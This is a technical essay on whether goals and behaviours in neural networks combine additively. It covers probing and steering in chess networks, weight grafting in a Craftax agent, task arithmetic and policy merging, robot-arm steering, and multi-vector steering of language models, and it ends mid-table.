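One of the six terms, imbalance, is an interaction. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) describes it as an adjustment for how different types of piece work together, and also lists a bonus for owning both bishops. If one bishop is worth 3 and the pair is worth 6.5, the interaction is 0.5. In the fitted sum for AlphaZero, imbalance had a small negative weight and contributed almost nothing. AlphaZero may still have learned interactions between pieces that Stockfish lacks. McGrath and colleagues could have tested for such interactions by including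 products of terms, such as material times king safety, and checking whether predictions improved on new positions.

Probes for imbalance and threats worked best in AlphaZero's early layers and much worse in later ones. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) similarly reports that human concepts become harder to detect in the later layers of a chess network. The later layers may have used these concepts and discarded them, or stored them in a form that linear probes can't read. Either way, a probe's success in an early layer reveals little about how the network combines the concepts at the end.

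### Winning moves that lose out

More recent studies intervene inside Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program trained much like AlphaZero. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) split the network into sparse features and removed them one at a time to find which supported each candidate move. They found that the pathways for different moves run largely in parallel. This is some evidence that the network represents moves separately, though moves are a means of winning rather than goals themselves.

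Their measure of influence, the change in a move's probability, can't show whether the pathways add. In one position, the network assigned a probability of 28.8 per cent to a checkmating move and 35.8 per cent to a pawn capture. Removing all support for the checkmate would raise the pawn capture's probability to 50.3 per cent even if the two pathways were unconnected, because probabilities must sum to 1.

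Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied a conflict inside the same program. They fed activations from intermediate layers straight into the output stage to see which move the network would have chosen at that point. In 8,648 puzzles with one clearly winning move, an intermediate layer gave that move but the final output did not. In 87.3 per cent of these "forgotten puzzles", the solution involved a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead.

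The network was still looking ahead in these positions. Probes could predict the third move of the solution with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in puzzles the network solved. Probes on an untrained network also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so part of that gap comes from the positions themselves. Sandmann and colleagues tested whether the network used this information by cutting a single connection that carries it from one square to another. In one puzzle, this lowered the probability of the correct move from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent.

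They suspected that a preference for safe play was overriding the solution, so they steered the network against each of four safety-related terms from Stockfish, one at a time. The best edit reduced the emphasis on countering the opponent's threats and made the network choose the solution in 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the edited network solved 519 more and failed 129 it had previously solved. Random vectors helped much less. The edited network also solved about a third of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the edit did more than uncover answers the network had already found.

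Here, the network's skill at looking ahead conflicts with a rule of thumb it uses to evaluate positions, though both normally help it win. Sandmann and colleagues checked that the training method would have favoured the right move in these puzzles, and it put an average of 93.1 per cent of its weight on that move.

Some of the evidence fits a sum better than the switch that "override" suggests. Cutting the look-ahead connection lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the forgotten puzzles. It should have made no difference if the preference for safety had switched the look-ahead off. So the look-ahead, unlike a suppressed route in Sokoban, still affected the output even though it did not determine the move.

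The pull may still depend on context. Edits to the look-ahead had somewhat smaller effects in forgotten puzzles than in solved ones. The researchers attributed this to the correct move's lower starting probability, but log-odds have no lower bound, so a low starting point wouldn't shrink the effects if the two influences simply added. A fairer comparison would run the two-by-two test on each puzzle, using one edit to cut the look-ahead connection and the other to steer against safety.

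## Changing goals through the weights

Editing a network's parameters, or weights, changes the network permanently, while an edit to its activations lasts only as long as someone keeps applying it. If the weights stored each goal separately, an engineer could fine-tune a policy (train it further) on each of two new rewards, add the two sets of weight changes together, and get a policy that pursues both goals.

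In *Searching for Goals*, Bush, first author of the Sokoban probing study, tried to redirect one agent by editing its activations and then its weights. The agent plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. It earns reward for increasingly complex achievements, which require it to survive, fight monsters, gather materials and make tools. The policy is a transformer with about 5 million parameters, trained for a billion steps. Bush chose Craftax because it has no single end goal and many tasks have prerequisites. For instance, a pickaxe requires a crafting table, which requires wood. An agent might therefore benefit from storing what it is currently trying to do.

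### Probes that found nothing extra

Bush trained linear probes to predict the agent's next achievement, the next item it would gather or craft, and the next square it would interact with. The probes were accurate, but so were probes on the raw observation, because the agent's surroundings and inventory usually make the next step obvious. Steering the agent with the probes' vectors did not make it pursue other goals. Bush concludes that the agent does not linearly represent these goals.

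The accuracy scores are weak evidence for that. If the observation already shows what comes next, a probe on the activations can't predict it much better than a probe on the observation, even if the agent stores its target explicitly. The failed steering is better evidence, though probe vectors can miss what a network uses, as they often did for the agent's own movement in Sokoban.

### Copying a few weights

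The second approach, called *grafting*, worked better:

1. Fine-tune the agent for 50 million steps on a new reward, such as one for killing cows and nothing else, with a heavy penalty on changing the weights.
2. Rank the weights by how much they changed.
3. Copy the new values of the most-changed weights into the original agent and leave its other weights alone.
4. Measure how much of the new reward this agent earns over 1,000 episodes.

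Bush did this for 12 rewards: hunting one of four creatures, making torches or arrows, gathering one of four materials, and placing stone on water or lava. Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01 to 1 per cent of the total, was enough to match the fine-tuned agent on its new reward.

The number is small partly because the penalty discourages widespread changes. The result shows that changing a few weights is enough to redirect the agent, but the original agent's goals may not be stored in those weights.

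Bush also fine-tuned the agent five times on the same reward with different environment seeds, and many of the same weights changed most each time. Five random sets of 25,000 weights would almost certainly have none in common. More overlap than chance is unsurprising, though, because all five runs started from the same network and some weights may change a lot under any reward. The sets for two different rewards, hunting zombies and hunting skeletons, also overlapped considerably, which Bush attributes to shared skills such as exploration and combat. The copied weights may therefore hold skills as much as goals.

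Bush interprets the agent as having reflexes tied to particular goals and no long-range reasoning that someone could aim at a new target. Fine-tuning on coal, for example, might just strengthen rules of thumb that help the agent gather coal. This is close to shard theory and far from Wentworth's idea of a single replaceable target. Bush calls the evidence on whether the weights evaluate goals inconclusive. Grafting alone can't settle the question, because fine-tuning would change a stored target as readily as a reflex. If there were a single stored target, though, we might expect every reward to change much the same weights, but to different values.

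### Copying two goals at once

Bush also copied weights for two rewards into the same agent, using the 2,500 or 25,000 weights that had changed most for each reward. If a weight was in both sets, Bush used the average of its two new values. The agent then generally pursued both goals. This is evidence against a single stored target, which could hardly have represented both.

It doesn't show that the goals add. Bush reports how much of the gain on a main goal survives when the agent also receives the weights for an additional goal. Call this share *r*, and let *s* be the effect of the additional weights alone on the main goal's reward, as a fraction of the same gain. The interaction, in the same units, is

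I = *r* − 1 − *s*.

Suppose the weights for hunting skeletons, copied alone, provide 40 per cent of the gain on hunting zombies. If copying both sets of weights preserves the full gain on zombies, *r* is 1 and *s* is 0.4, so the interaction is −0.4. A perfect score on Bush's measure can hide a large interaction. The measure can also indicate interference when there is none in the network, because an agent that spends time making torches has less time to hunt cows.

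A test of the logits in situations where the two goals conflict is still missing. A researcher could place a cow on one side of the agent and coal equally far away on the other, and let L be the logit of a step towards the cow minus the logit of a step towards the coal. The researcher would measure L for the original agent, the two agents with one graft each and the agent with both. The researcher should also measure all four agents' returns on the original reward, because Bush measured only the new rewards, and earlier goals can persist through later training, as they did in the agents trained on coloured shapes.

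If the two sets share no weights, copying both is the same as adding both changes. Any shared weights are averaged, so if one graft raises a weight by 4 and the other raises it by 2, the combined graft raises it by 3, whereas adding the changes would raise it by 6. Interactions should therefore be larger for zombies and skeletons than for a pair with little overlap. Repeating the test with summed changes would show how much of the interaction comes from averaging. Any interaction between sets with no weights in common must come from how the network uses them together.

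### Task arithmetic and rewarded soups

Grafting resembles an older method that uses every weight. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, define a *task vector* as the weights after fine-tuning minus the weights before. If θ₀ is the original set of weights and θ_A is the set after fine-tuning on task A, the task vector is τ_A = θ_A − θ₀. Two tasks combine as

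θ_new = θ₀ + α_A τ_A + α_B τ_B,

where the αs set the strength of each change. A negative α is meant to weaken a behaviour. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) tests this by subtracting a task vector as far as possible while the model keeps at least 95 per cent of its performance on a control task. An engineer who wanted to remove one goal would need a similar check on the others.

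*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) argues that task arithmetic requires *weight disentanglement*, meaning that each task vector changes the model's behaviour only on its own task. This is easier when the tasks have different inputs, such as photographs of cars and handwritten digits. The cheese and corner goals both apply to the same image of the same maze, so they could interact even in a model with well-disentangled tasks.

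*Rewarded soups* apply a similar idea to rewards. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, start from one pre-trained network, train a separate copy on each reward, and average the copies' weights:

θ_soup = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂, with λ₁ + λ₂ = 1.

This is task arithmetic with coefficients that sum to 1. The method relies on the soup scoring at least as well on each reward as the average of the copies' scores, weighted by the same coefficients. That is a lower bound, so it can hold even if the effects don't add. When Rame and colleagues varied the mix in an image-captioning test, one reward changed linearly and the other followed a curve.

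They also trained simulated humanoids to walk, with one reward for speed alone and another that also penalised large actions. The averaged policies balanced speed and caution better than a straight line between the two original policies' scores would predict, although a policy trained directly on an equal mix of the rewards did slightly better. The method requires the copies to start from the same pre-trained network, which keeps their weights close together. Averaging networks trained separately from scratch generally fails.

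### Merging policies trained by reinforcement learning

Studies from 2026 report conflicting results on how well reinforcement-trained models merge. Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enough is as good as a feast*, trained copies of an 8-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, code, instruction following, logic puzzles and ranking, then merged them in pairs. Merging by task arithmetic lowered the reinforcement-trained models' average score by 8.3 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for models trained to imitate example answers. The loss ranged from 0.9 per cent on instruction following to 29 per cent on logic puzzles.

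Reinforcement learning also changed the weights less than imitation did. For mathematics, the overall size of the change was 0.78, against 6.5. Smaller changes tend to interact less, which may explain part of the advantage.

In *Sparsity Curse*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) found much worse interference when they merged publicly available models. The base model scored 71.5 per cent on a set of mathematics problems, and two 7-billion-parameter models trained from it scored 72.5 and 80.1. If these gains in score had added, the merged model would have scored between 71.5 and 81.1 per cent, depending on α, but task arithmetic gave 54.3. Both models had been trained on mathematics, so competing goals are an unlikely explanation. Wu and colleagues suggest that models trained independently learn different, fragile ways of solving the same problems.

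Wu and colleagues found that models trained by imitation merged well, the opposite of Ren and colleagues' result. In their main example, the merged model beat its parents' average on the same problems by 12.7 points, but mainly because one parent had fallen to 45.5 per cent. The merged model scored 71.3, no better than the original model. Ren and colleagues trained their models in one controlled set of experiments, while Wu and colleagues used models from different developers.

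Overlap turns out to be an unreliable guide to interference. Among Wu and colleagues' three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, the one with the fewest weights changed in opposite directions lost 22 points on the mathematics problems under task arithmetic, while another pair lost only 9. McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, trained one model on easy digital tasks and another on harder ones. Their changes overlapped in about 65 per cent of positions but pointed in nearly unrelated directions, with a cosine of 0.06 to 0.10. (A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Changes of (1, 1) and (1, −1) to two weights overlap completely and have a cosine of 0.)

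McClendon's merged models completed 14.3 and 15.5 per cent of 168 test tasks, compared with 16.1 per cent for a model trained on both sets. These differences are within the noise, though the merged models earned clearly less partial credit. Wu and colleagues' models also had nearly perpendicular weight changes but merged badly, so a small cosine between two changes doesn't guarantee that they will add.

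In *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, the closest parallel to Bush's grafts, Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026) merged three agents trained for coding, using tools and handling long texts. Training had changed 3.2, 46.2 and 54.3 per cent of the original model's weights. When the researchers copied only the weights that one agent alone had changed, the model improved at that agent's speciality and got hardly any worse at other tasks. Shrinking those changes to a third of their size, as averaging three agents would, sharply reduced the gain. Their merging method therefore keeps these changes at full size and averages only the changes to weights that more than one agent had changed.

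Their published scores allow a rough test of whether the effects add. The "sum" column below adds each agent's separate gain or loss to the original model's score.

| Test | Original | Coding | Tools | Memory | Sum | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (LiveBench) | 28.4 | 37.7 | 31.8 | 39.3 | 52.1 | 38.3 |
| Shorter texts (HotpotQA, 7K) | 60.9 | 58.6 | 58.6 | 78.9 | 74.2 | 75.8 |
| Long texts (SQuAD, 64K) | 58.6 | 44.2 | 47.0 | 77.3 | 51.3 | 79.7 |
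| Average of all 12 tests | 48.7 | 49.4 | 54.2 | 57.8 | 63.9 | 64.8 |

On average, the merged model scores within a point of the sum, but only because its deviations cancel out. It falls 14 points short in coding and exceeds the sum by 28 points on the long texts, so the average alone overstates how closely the agents' abilities add. Part of the deviation may come from averaging the shared weights, and test scores are a poor scale for measuring addition.

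For robots, choosing among policies can work better than combining them. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Train Together or Merge Later?*, trained separate policies for 18 simulated kitchen tasks. Reinforcement learning raised the policies' average success rate by 10.6 percentage points, but plain weight averaging kept only 2.7 points of that gain. The policy for moving around the kitchen succeeded 68 per cent of the time, while the averaged policy succeeded at that task 6 per cent of the time.

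Zhang and colleagues did better by choosing which policies to merge based on the instruction and the first camera images. This raised the average success rate on the kitchen tasks to 74.1 per cent, close to the 76.2 per cent achieved by the separate policies. On a second set of tasks, their method selected an average of only 1.08 policies, and always merging the top two lowered success from 73.2 to 66.2 per cent. In practice, the method is mostly gating, since it usually runs one policy instead of merging several.

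### Why weights and activations add differently

A layer multiplies its input *x* by a grid of weights *W*. Adding a steering vector *v* to the result gives *Wx* + *v*, so the change is the same for every input. Adding *A* to the weights instead gives *Wx* + *Ax*, where the change depends on the input. A weight edit could therefore strengthen the policy's tendency to move toward cheese only when cheese is visible.

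The two kinds of edit are still related. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues) describes both as weight changes produced by a control signal, and *Steer2Edit* (2026) uses steering vectors to guide weight edits. For a given input *x*, changing one layer's weights by *A* has the same effect as adding the vector *Ax* to the layer's output before any rectifier. The effects of two such edits to the same layer add exactly in that output.

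The difference appears when the edits are in successive layers. In a network with two layers and no rectifiers, the effects of steering vectors always add. But if *A* changes the first layer's weights and *B* changes the second's, the output is

(*W*₂ + *B*)(*W*₁ + *A*)*x* = *W*₂*W*₁*x* + *W*₂*Ax* + *BW*₁*x* + *BAx*.

The last term is an interaction. For example, suppose the input and both weights are 1. Raising the first weight to 2 gives an output of 2, raising the second to 3 gives 3, and doing both gives 6. The interaction is 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2, even though the edits share no weights and the network has no rectifiers. Even non-overlapping grafts could therefore interact in Craftax.

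This multiplication can also make a merged policy perform worse, even when the two original policies behave identically. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, one policy multiplies its input by 1 and then by 1, while another multiplies it by ½ and then by 2. Both return the input unchanged. Averaging their weights gives ¾ and 1½, so the merged policy multiplies its input by 9/8. They reduced this kind of mismatch in their robot policies by having every policy use the same parts to convert between physical actions and internal activations. Average success across four merging methods rose from 17.0 to 52.8 per cent.

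Weight edits can also combine additively when steering vectors don't. Suppose one weight change affects only mazes with cheese on the left and another affects only mazes with cheese on the right. In a maze with one piece of cheese, at most one of the changes has an effect, so the two can't interact. Two steering vectors applied in every maze could still saturate the same rectifier. A failed merger of weight changes is therefore weak evidence against additive goals in the activations, and success with steering vectors doesn't guarantee that the corresponding weight changes will add.

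## Tests in robot policies and language models

Most of the policies described so far learned from a reward in a game. Robot policies learn much of what they do by imitating recorded demonstrations, and language models by predicting text. Reinforcement learning comes later, if it is used at all.

Researchers often steer a style in these systems rather than a goal. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) covers 50 behaviours of a language model in five groups: persona archetypes, personality traits, misaligned behaviours, formatting cues and imitations of public figures. Few of these are goals in the behavioural sense. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) comes closer to steering goals, because it steers a model during economic games and records how much money the model shares or whether it cooperates, as well as how strongly its wording expresses the trait.

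So these experiments can tell us whether edits add in large networks, but they say less about goals.

### Steering a robot arm

A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) steered one such model in a simulator, where its task was to put a white mug on the left plate and a yellow-and-white mug on the right plate. A small network called the *action head* turns the model's last-layer activations into the next eight movements.

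The researchers chose seven quantities, such as the height of a mug or its distance from its plate. For each one, they trained a probe to predict how a set of movements would change it, then pushed the activations in a direction derived from the probe. The table gives the median difference in millimetres between the strongest push up and the strongest push down. For distances, a positive number means closer.

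| Quantity | Probe's direction | Corrected for the action head | Best possible (from the simulator) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the gripper | 0.4 | 9.8 | 9.5 |
| Height of the white mug | 2.1 | 12.9 | 12.9 |
| Height of the yellow-and-white mug | 5.5 | 11.2 | 11.6 |
| White mug to its plate | 7.6 | 11.9 | 12.3 |
| Yellow-and-white mug to its plate | 9.2 | 12.2 | 12.4 |
| Gripper to the white mug | 5.3 | 8.9 | 9.0 |
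| Gripper to the yellow-and-white mug | 1.7 | 9.3 | 9.4 |

The correction matters because a probe's direction shows only how to change the probe's reading, and the action head may respond to that change weakly or in the opposite way. The corrected direction makes the head produce movements that, by the probe's estimate, raise the quantity. It raised the quantity steadily at 138 of the 140 states tested.

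A probe for the current situation was even less useful for steering. Pushing the activations towards "the white mug is close to its plate" left the mug 11.3 mm further away. Jeong and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that the policy compensates for what it perceives, much as a thermostat turns the heating down if you warm its sensor. This is the distinction between belief and desire that came up with the maze channels, and here the two have opposite effects.

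They also steered continuously for 2.4 seconds. Without steering, the gripper ended 11.8 cm from the white mug. Steering towards the mug brought it to 9 cm and steering away left it at 20 cm, so steering away had about three times the effect. The robot was already heading for this mug, so perhaps it had little room to approach faster. For the yellow-and-white mug, the effects were nearly symmetrical: the gripper ended 24.1 cm away when steered towards it, 26.9 cm without steering and 29.8 cm when steered away. Steering changed the robot's path, but in every case it still went for the white mug first.

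Jeong and colleagues never steered two quantities at once, but their theory predicts that the effects would add. In their idealised policy, steering with strength α multiplies the probability of each possible movement by e^(α*q*), where *q* is the value of the quantity that the movement would lead to. Steering two quantities would multiply it by e^(α*q*₁ + β*q*₂), so the log-odds between any two movements would change by exactly the sum of the separate changes.

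Even in the ideal case, the average outcomes of two edits would not add. In a toy version with 671 possible movements, steering with a strength of 4 moved a vehicle sideways by 0.134 on average. A strength of 8, equivalent to making the same edit twice, moved it by 0.255, less than the 0.268 that addition would give. No strength could move it further than 0.688.

Unlike the idealised policy, the real model picks its movements deterministically, and its action head is an ordinary nonlinear network. Researchers could still run the two-by-two test on it by steering towards one mug and away from the other, separately and together. But the edits in the table changed the activations by at most 4 per cent of their size, and finding no interaction between edits that small would be weak evidence that the goals combine additively. The test would need edits strong enough to change which mug the robot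 reaches for.

### Progress that a probe can read but not change

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, studied a single quantity, the fraction of the task remaining, in a different robot model, π0.5. They distinguish three claims that people often confuse. A quantity is *weakly decodable* if a probe can read it in situations like those it trained on. It is *strongly decodable* if the same probe still reads it correctly after the researcher changes what the quantity depends on. It is *steerable* if changing it in the activations makes the policy act as though the quantity itself had changed.

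Their first probe passed only the easiest of these tests. It explained 95 per cent of the variation in progress, but its output barely changed when they replaced "pear" with "apple" in the instruction. It was probably relying on the camera images alone. They trained another probe at a later layer, with "no progress" as the correct output whenever the instruction didn't match the scene. This probe responded to the swap, but explained only 33 per cent of the variation.

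To test steering, Bhardwaj and colleagues used the first probe's direction to advance the apparent progress by 20 percentage points at the first layer. Probes at the later layers detected no change, and the robot's actions did not resemble those from later in the demonstration. They conclude that progress isn't steerable.

That seems too strong. They tried only one direction, at one layer, and took it from the probe that ignored the instruction. They also used the probe's direction without correcting it for the rest of the network, an approach that often worked badly for Jeong and colleagues. A corrected direction might work. Because the study involved only one quantity, it provides no evidence for or against addition.

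### A language model in a grid world

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) instructed a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, to reach the goal square of a maze in as few steps as possible. Using a maze makes the model easier to compare with the mouse. The model reads the grid as text, reasons in words and then picks a direction.

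The researchers trained probes to predict what each square of the grid contained from the network's activations. A small nonlinear probe got up to 75.7 per cent of squares right, while a linear probe got 39.1 per cent on the same grids. The nonlinear probe's top prediction for the goal's location was off by less than two squares on average, even on the largest grids. The activations therefore hold an approximate map that includes the goal, but not in a form that a simple steering vector could easily target.

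They then tried to move the goal by patching, which means copying activations from one run into another. They used pairs of grids in which the goal or the agent was in different places, so that no action was right for both. Patching any one of three layers never changed the chosen action in 456 attempts. Patching all layers together changed it, provided that they patched the tokens describing the grid or the last token before the answer. In a control where the same action was right for both grids, patching never changed the chosen action in 144 attempts.

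This appears to be a very large interaction, since editing any single layer leaves the decision unchanged but editing all the layers together reverses it. However, the outcome is all or nothing, like the success rates in Sokoban, so each layer's edit might still contribute its share to the logits.

The model's structure is another reason to expect single-layer edits to fail. In the maze network, the later layers get all their information about the maze through the edited layer. In a transformer, attention can copy information from earlier tokens to later ones at every layer. By the time the researcher patches the grid's tokens at layer 15, other tokens may already hold copies of the goal's location from layers 1 to 14. Redirecting the model would require changing all the copies.

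Two more experiments by Arghal and colleagues set up a conflict similar to the mouse's, but the researchers did not look for it inside the network. In the first, the instructions explained that keys open doors, but the grid contained a key and no door. The model picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. In the second, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one had a key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. The researchers suspect that the goal in the prompt conflicted with an association between keys and progress that the model had learned from its training text.

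A weak preference for the key that adds to the main goal would produce this pattern, since it would matter most when the paths are otherwise equal. A tie-breaking rule that applies only when they are equal would also produce it. Lengthening the path with the key one step at a time could distinguish the two. The model's preference for that path should fade gradually if the goals add, but vanish at the first extra step if the key only breaks ties.

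### Merging several vectors into one

The experiments that combine edits come from work on style and personality. In an early attempt, *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) made vectors for five behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat: agreeableness, short-sightedness, wealth-seeking, opposition to immigration and political sycophancy. Each vector was the average difference between activations on answers that matched the behaviour and on answers that didn't. Four vectors worked alone, but the one for sycophancy had a negligible effect.

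They then merged all five into one vector in eight ways, using a sum or an average, with or without weights, and either adding or subtracting the result. Only short-sightedness still moved substantially in the intended direction. The effect on wealth-seeking disappeared, and opposition to immigration tended to move the wrong way.

Adding the sum of five vectors to a layer is the same operation as adding them one by one, so any problem with merging arises in the later layers. The sizes of the edits may explain much of it. Averaging five vectors leaves only a fifth of each. Summing them keeps each at full strength but pushes the activations much further from their normal range than any one vector does. Some of the merged vectors did make the model give nearly the same answer to every question.

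Injecting the five vectors at neighbouring layers, one per layer, worked better. Short-sightedness and wealth-seeking responded about as much as they had to their own vectors alone. Agreeableness and opposition to immigration responded less, and erratically. The model's accuracy at predicting ordinary text fell by only a couple of percentage points. This was encouraging for 2024, but it is unclear why separating the vectors helped, since a vector added at layer 11 is still in the model's running total at layer 15, along with the other four.

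### Two writing styles at once

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) repeated the exercise in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* with 36 vectors for writing styles, such as rhetorical questions, archaic language and emojis. They used two newer models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B. Another language model scored each text from 0 to 100 for coherence and for how strongly it expressed the style.

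They compared four ways of applying two vectors:

- *Orthogonalised*: remove from the second vector whatever it has in common with the first, then add both.
- *Different layers*: add each vector at its own layer.
- *Tuned mean*: average the two vectors, each at the strength that worked best for it alone.
- *Unit norm*: scale both vectors to the same length, average them and multiply by a fixed number.

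A vector applied alone produced an average style score of about 76 in Qwen and 72 in Llama. The table shows the average score for the two styles together, with the change from that baseline in brackets.

| Method | Qwen: style | Qwen: coherence | Llama: style | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalised | 46.8 (−28.5) | 36.8 | 56.5 (−15.7) | 56.0 |
| Different layers | 49.9 (−26.6) | 40.5 | 53.0 (−18.9) | 47.7 |
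| Tuned mean | 45.4 (−29.9) | 47.9 | 52.3 (−19.9) | 65.0 |
| Unit norm, layer 16 | 36.5 (−40.1) | 97.0 | 46.2 (−25.7) | 94.5 |
| Unit norm, layer 20 | 56.4 (−20.1) | 75.9 | 49.2 (−22.7) | 87.6 |

Every method performed considerably worse. Using separate layers, a remedy that had looked promising in 2024, produced some of the least coherent text. With four vectors, most methods produced summaries and emails that showed none of the requested styles or went against them.

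Interference between the styles probably accounts for less of this than the table suggests. The first two methods apply both vectors at close to full strength, so the total edit is larger than either alone and the text becomes incoherent. Averaging instead makes each vector weaker. In the unit-norm method, each vector is added at about its natural size when there are two and about half that when there are four. A vector used alone could be up to about five times its natural size, because the researchers had tuned its strength. Some of the style is therefore lost because each vector is weaker, which would also explain why the unit-norm texts became more coherent as the number of vectors rose.

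Side effects further complicate the comparison. Suppose a vector for formal tone raises the formality score by 40 and a vector for emojis lowers it by 10. If both together raise it by 30, the gain is 10 points smaller than with the formal-tone vector alone, even though the effects add perfectly. Measuring the interaction requires the score for each style under the other style's vector alone, the same term that was missing from the Craftax grafts.

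### What orthogonality can and can't do

Researchers often try to prevent interference by making vectors *orthogonal*, or perpendicular. If the first style's vector is (1, 0) and the second's is (0.6, 0.8), their sum is (1.6, 0.8), so adding the second vector increases the component along the first style's direction by 60 per cent. Removing the overlap changes the second vector to (0, 0.8) and the sum to (1, 0.8). Any later part of the network that depends only on the first direction then receives the same input as it would from the first vector alone.

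Later layers may read more than that direction, so edits that are orthogonal, and therefore do not overlap at the edited layer, can still interact afterwards. Suppose a rectifier's input is the sum of the two numbers minus 1. The edits (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, and either one alone brings the input to 0 and leaves the output at 0. Both together bring the output to 1, so the interaction is 1.

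Removing the overlap can also discard part of what made the second vector work. Subbiah and colleagues found that orthogonalising did slightly better than using separate layers in Llama and slightly worse in Qwen, but both differences were about the size of the sampling error. They did not test adding both vectors at one layer with the overlap included, so the benefit of removing it is unknown.

### Editing only the words that matter

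The method with the best published numbers mostly avoids having two edits act in the same place. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, call it MAT-Steer. It edits the activation *a* of each token in the prompt as

*a* + *G*₁(*a*)θ₁ + *G*₂(*a*)θ₂ + …,

where each θ is the steering vector for one attribute, such as truthfulness, and each *G* is a gate between 0 and 1. In the question "How has immigration harmed the job market?", the gate for bias should open at "harmed" and stay nearly closed at "the".

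Training moves the activations of bad answers towards those of good ones, with three penalties to limit interference. One keeps the gates closed on answers that are already good. Another, a sparsity penalty, pushes most of the remaining gates towards zero, so that few vectors act on any one token. The third penalises vectors that aren't orthogonal.

They tested the method on multiple-choice questions about truthfulness, toxicity and bias. These are the percentages of correct answers for Llama-3.1-8B.

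| Method | Truthfulness | Toxicity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 49.9 | 48.1 | 51.8 |
| Ordinary steering | 52.7 | 52.6 | 53.5 |
| Best earlier steering method | 58.6 | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| MAT-Steer | 61.9 | 57.6 | 60.3 |

(The toxicity figure for the method with the best truthfulness and bias scores was slightly below that of a rival, at 54.7.)

For truthfulness, they also added the penalties one at a time. Training without any penalty scored 53.8 per cent. The penalty for editing good answers added 1.7 points, sparsity added 2.9, and orthogonality added 0.6. If those gains were additive, all three penalties together would reach 59.0. They reached 59.9, and then restoring each activation to its original length raised the score to 61.9. Most of the recovery therefore came from applying the vectors in fewer places, and hardly any came from making them orthogonal.

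Nguyen and colleagues compare MAT-Steer with steering every token, which could show how much of the improvement comes from choosing the right tokens. MAT-Steer scores 61.9 per cent for truthfulness, and steering every token scores 58.1 per cent. But the unsteered scores in that comparison are Qwen's, not Llama's, so the figures may not come from the same model.

Each gate depends on the original activation and not on the other gates, so at the edited layer the joint edit is exactly the sum of the separate ones. Restoring the activation's original length then breaks this additivity. If the activation is (1, 0, 0) and one edit adds (0, 1, 0), rescaling to the original length leaves 0.71 in the second position. If another edit adds (0, 0, 1) as well, that value falls to 0.58. The second edit weakens the first although the two are orthogonal. The model scores better with rescaling, so a method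 designed for good results need not be additive.

The scores also don't show whether the attributes interact. Testing for that would require training versions of MAT-Steer on one attribute at a time and scoring each version on all three. For writing quality, the researchers raised the number of attributes from one to five, and MAT-Steer's advantage over ordinary steering grew. But that advantage is measured as a win rate against other methods, which can rise because the other methods get worse.

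### Measuring the side effects

The *SteeringControl* benchmark (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) measures some of these missing side effects. It steers bias, harmful output or hallucination, one at a time, and then checks the other two along with behaviours that are never steered, such as sycophancy, reasoning and moral judgement. It uses 17 datasets.

Two scores summarise the results. *Effectiveness* is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves, so raising a score from 60 to 80 per cent counts as 0.5. *Entanglement* is how much steering changes behaviours it wasn't meant to change. Siu and colleagues tried five steering methods on versions of the same two models that Subbiah and colleagues used. No method was reliably best. The results depended on the combination of method, model and behaviour, and a poor combination could severely disturb other behaviours.

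One remedy in the benchmark is *conditional steering*, which applies a vector only when the activations are similar enough to a stored example of the situation the vector is meant for. It works like MAT-Steer's gates but is cruder. Both methods disturb the model less because they act less often.

Entanglement measures whether behaviours are represented separately, or at least can be edited separately. The benchmark never makes two edits together, so entanglement doesn't measure whether their effects add.

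### The same vector in a chat and in an agent

All these vectors come from short exchanges, but people increasingly run language models as agents that call tools over many steps. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, took vectors made from chats for a single trait and measured their effect at many strengths, both in chats and in agent tasks.

Researchers usually summarize such a comparison by dividing the effect in the agent by the effect in the chat. Pinto shows that this ratio depends on the dose. As the dose increased, the ratio fell from about 10 to 0.84 in Qwen2.5-7B and rose from 0.07 to 1.11 in Llama-3.1-8B. In all five cases, the effect looked stronger in agents at some doses and weaker at others. Moving from chat to agents mainly changed the dose needed for half the full effect, which fell from 33.0 to 20.6 in Qwen and rose from 4.8 to 5.9 in Llama.

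If "agent" is read as "a second steering vector", this becomes a warning about the two-by-two test. In an invented example, the probability that a model shows a trait is 1/(1 + e^(−(*d* − 4))), where *d* is the dose of the first vector. At every dose, adding the second vector has the same effect as raising *d* by 2.

| Dose of first vector | Its effect alone | Its effect with the second edit | Interaction |
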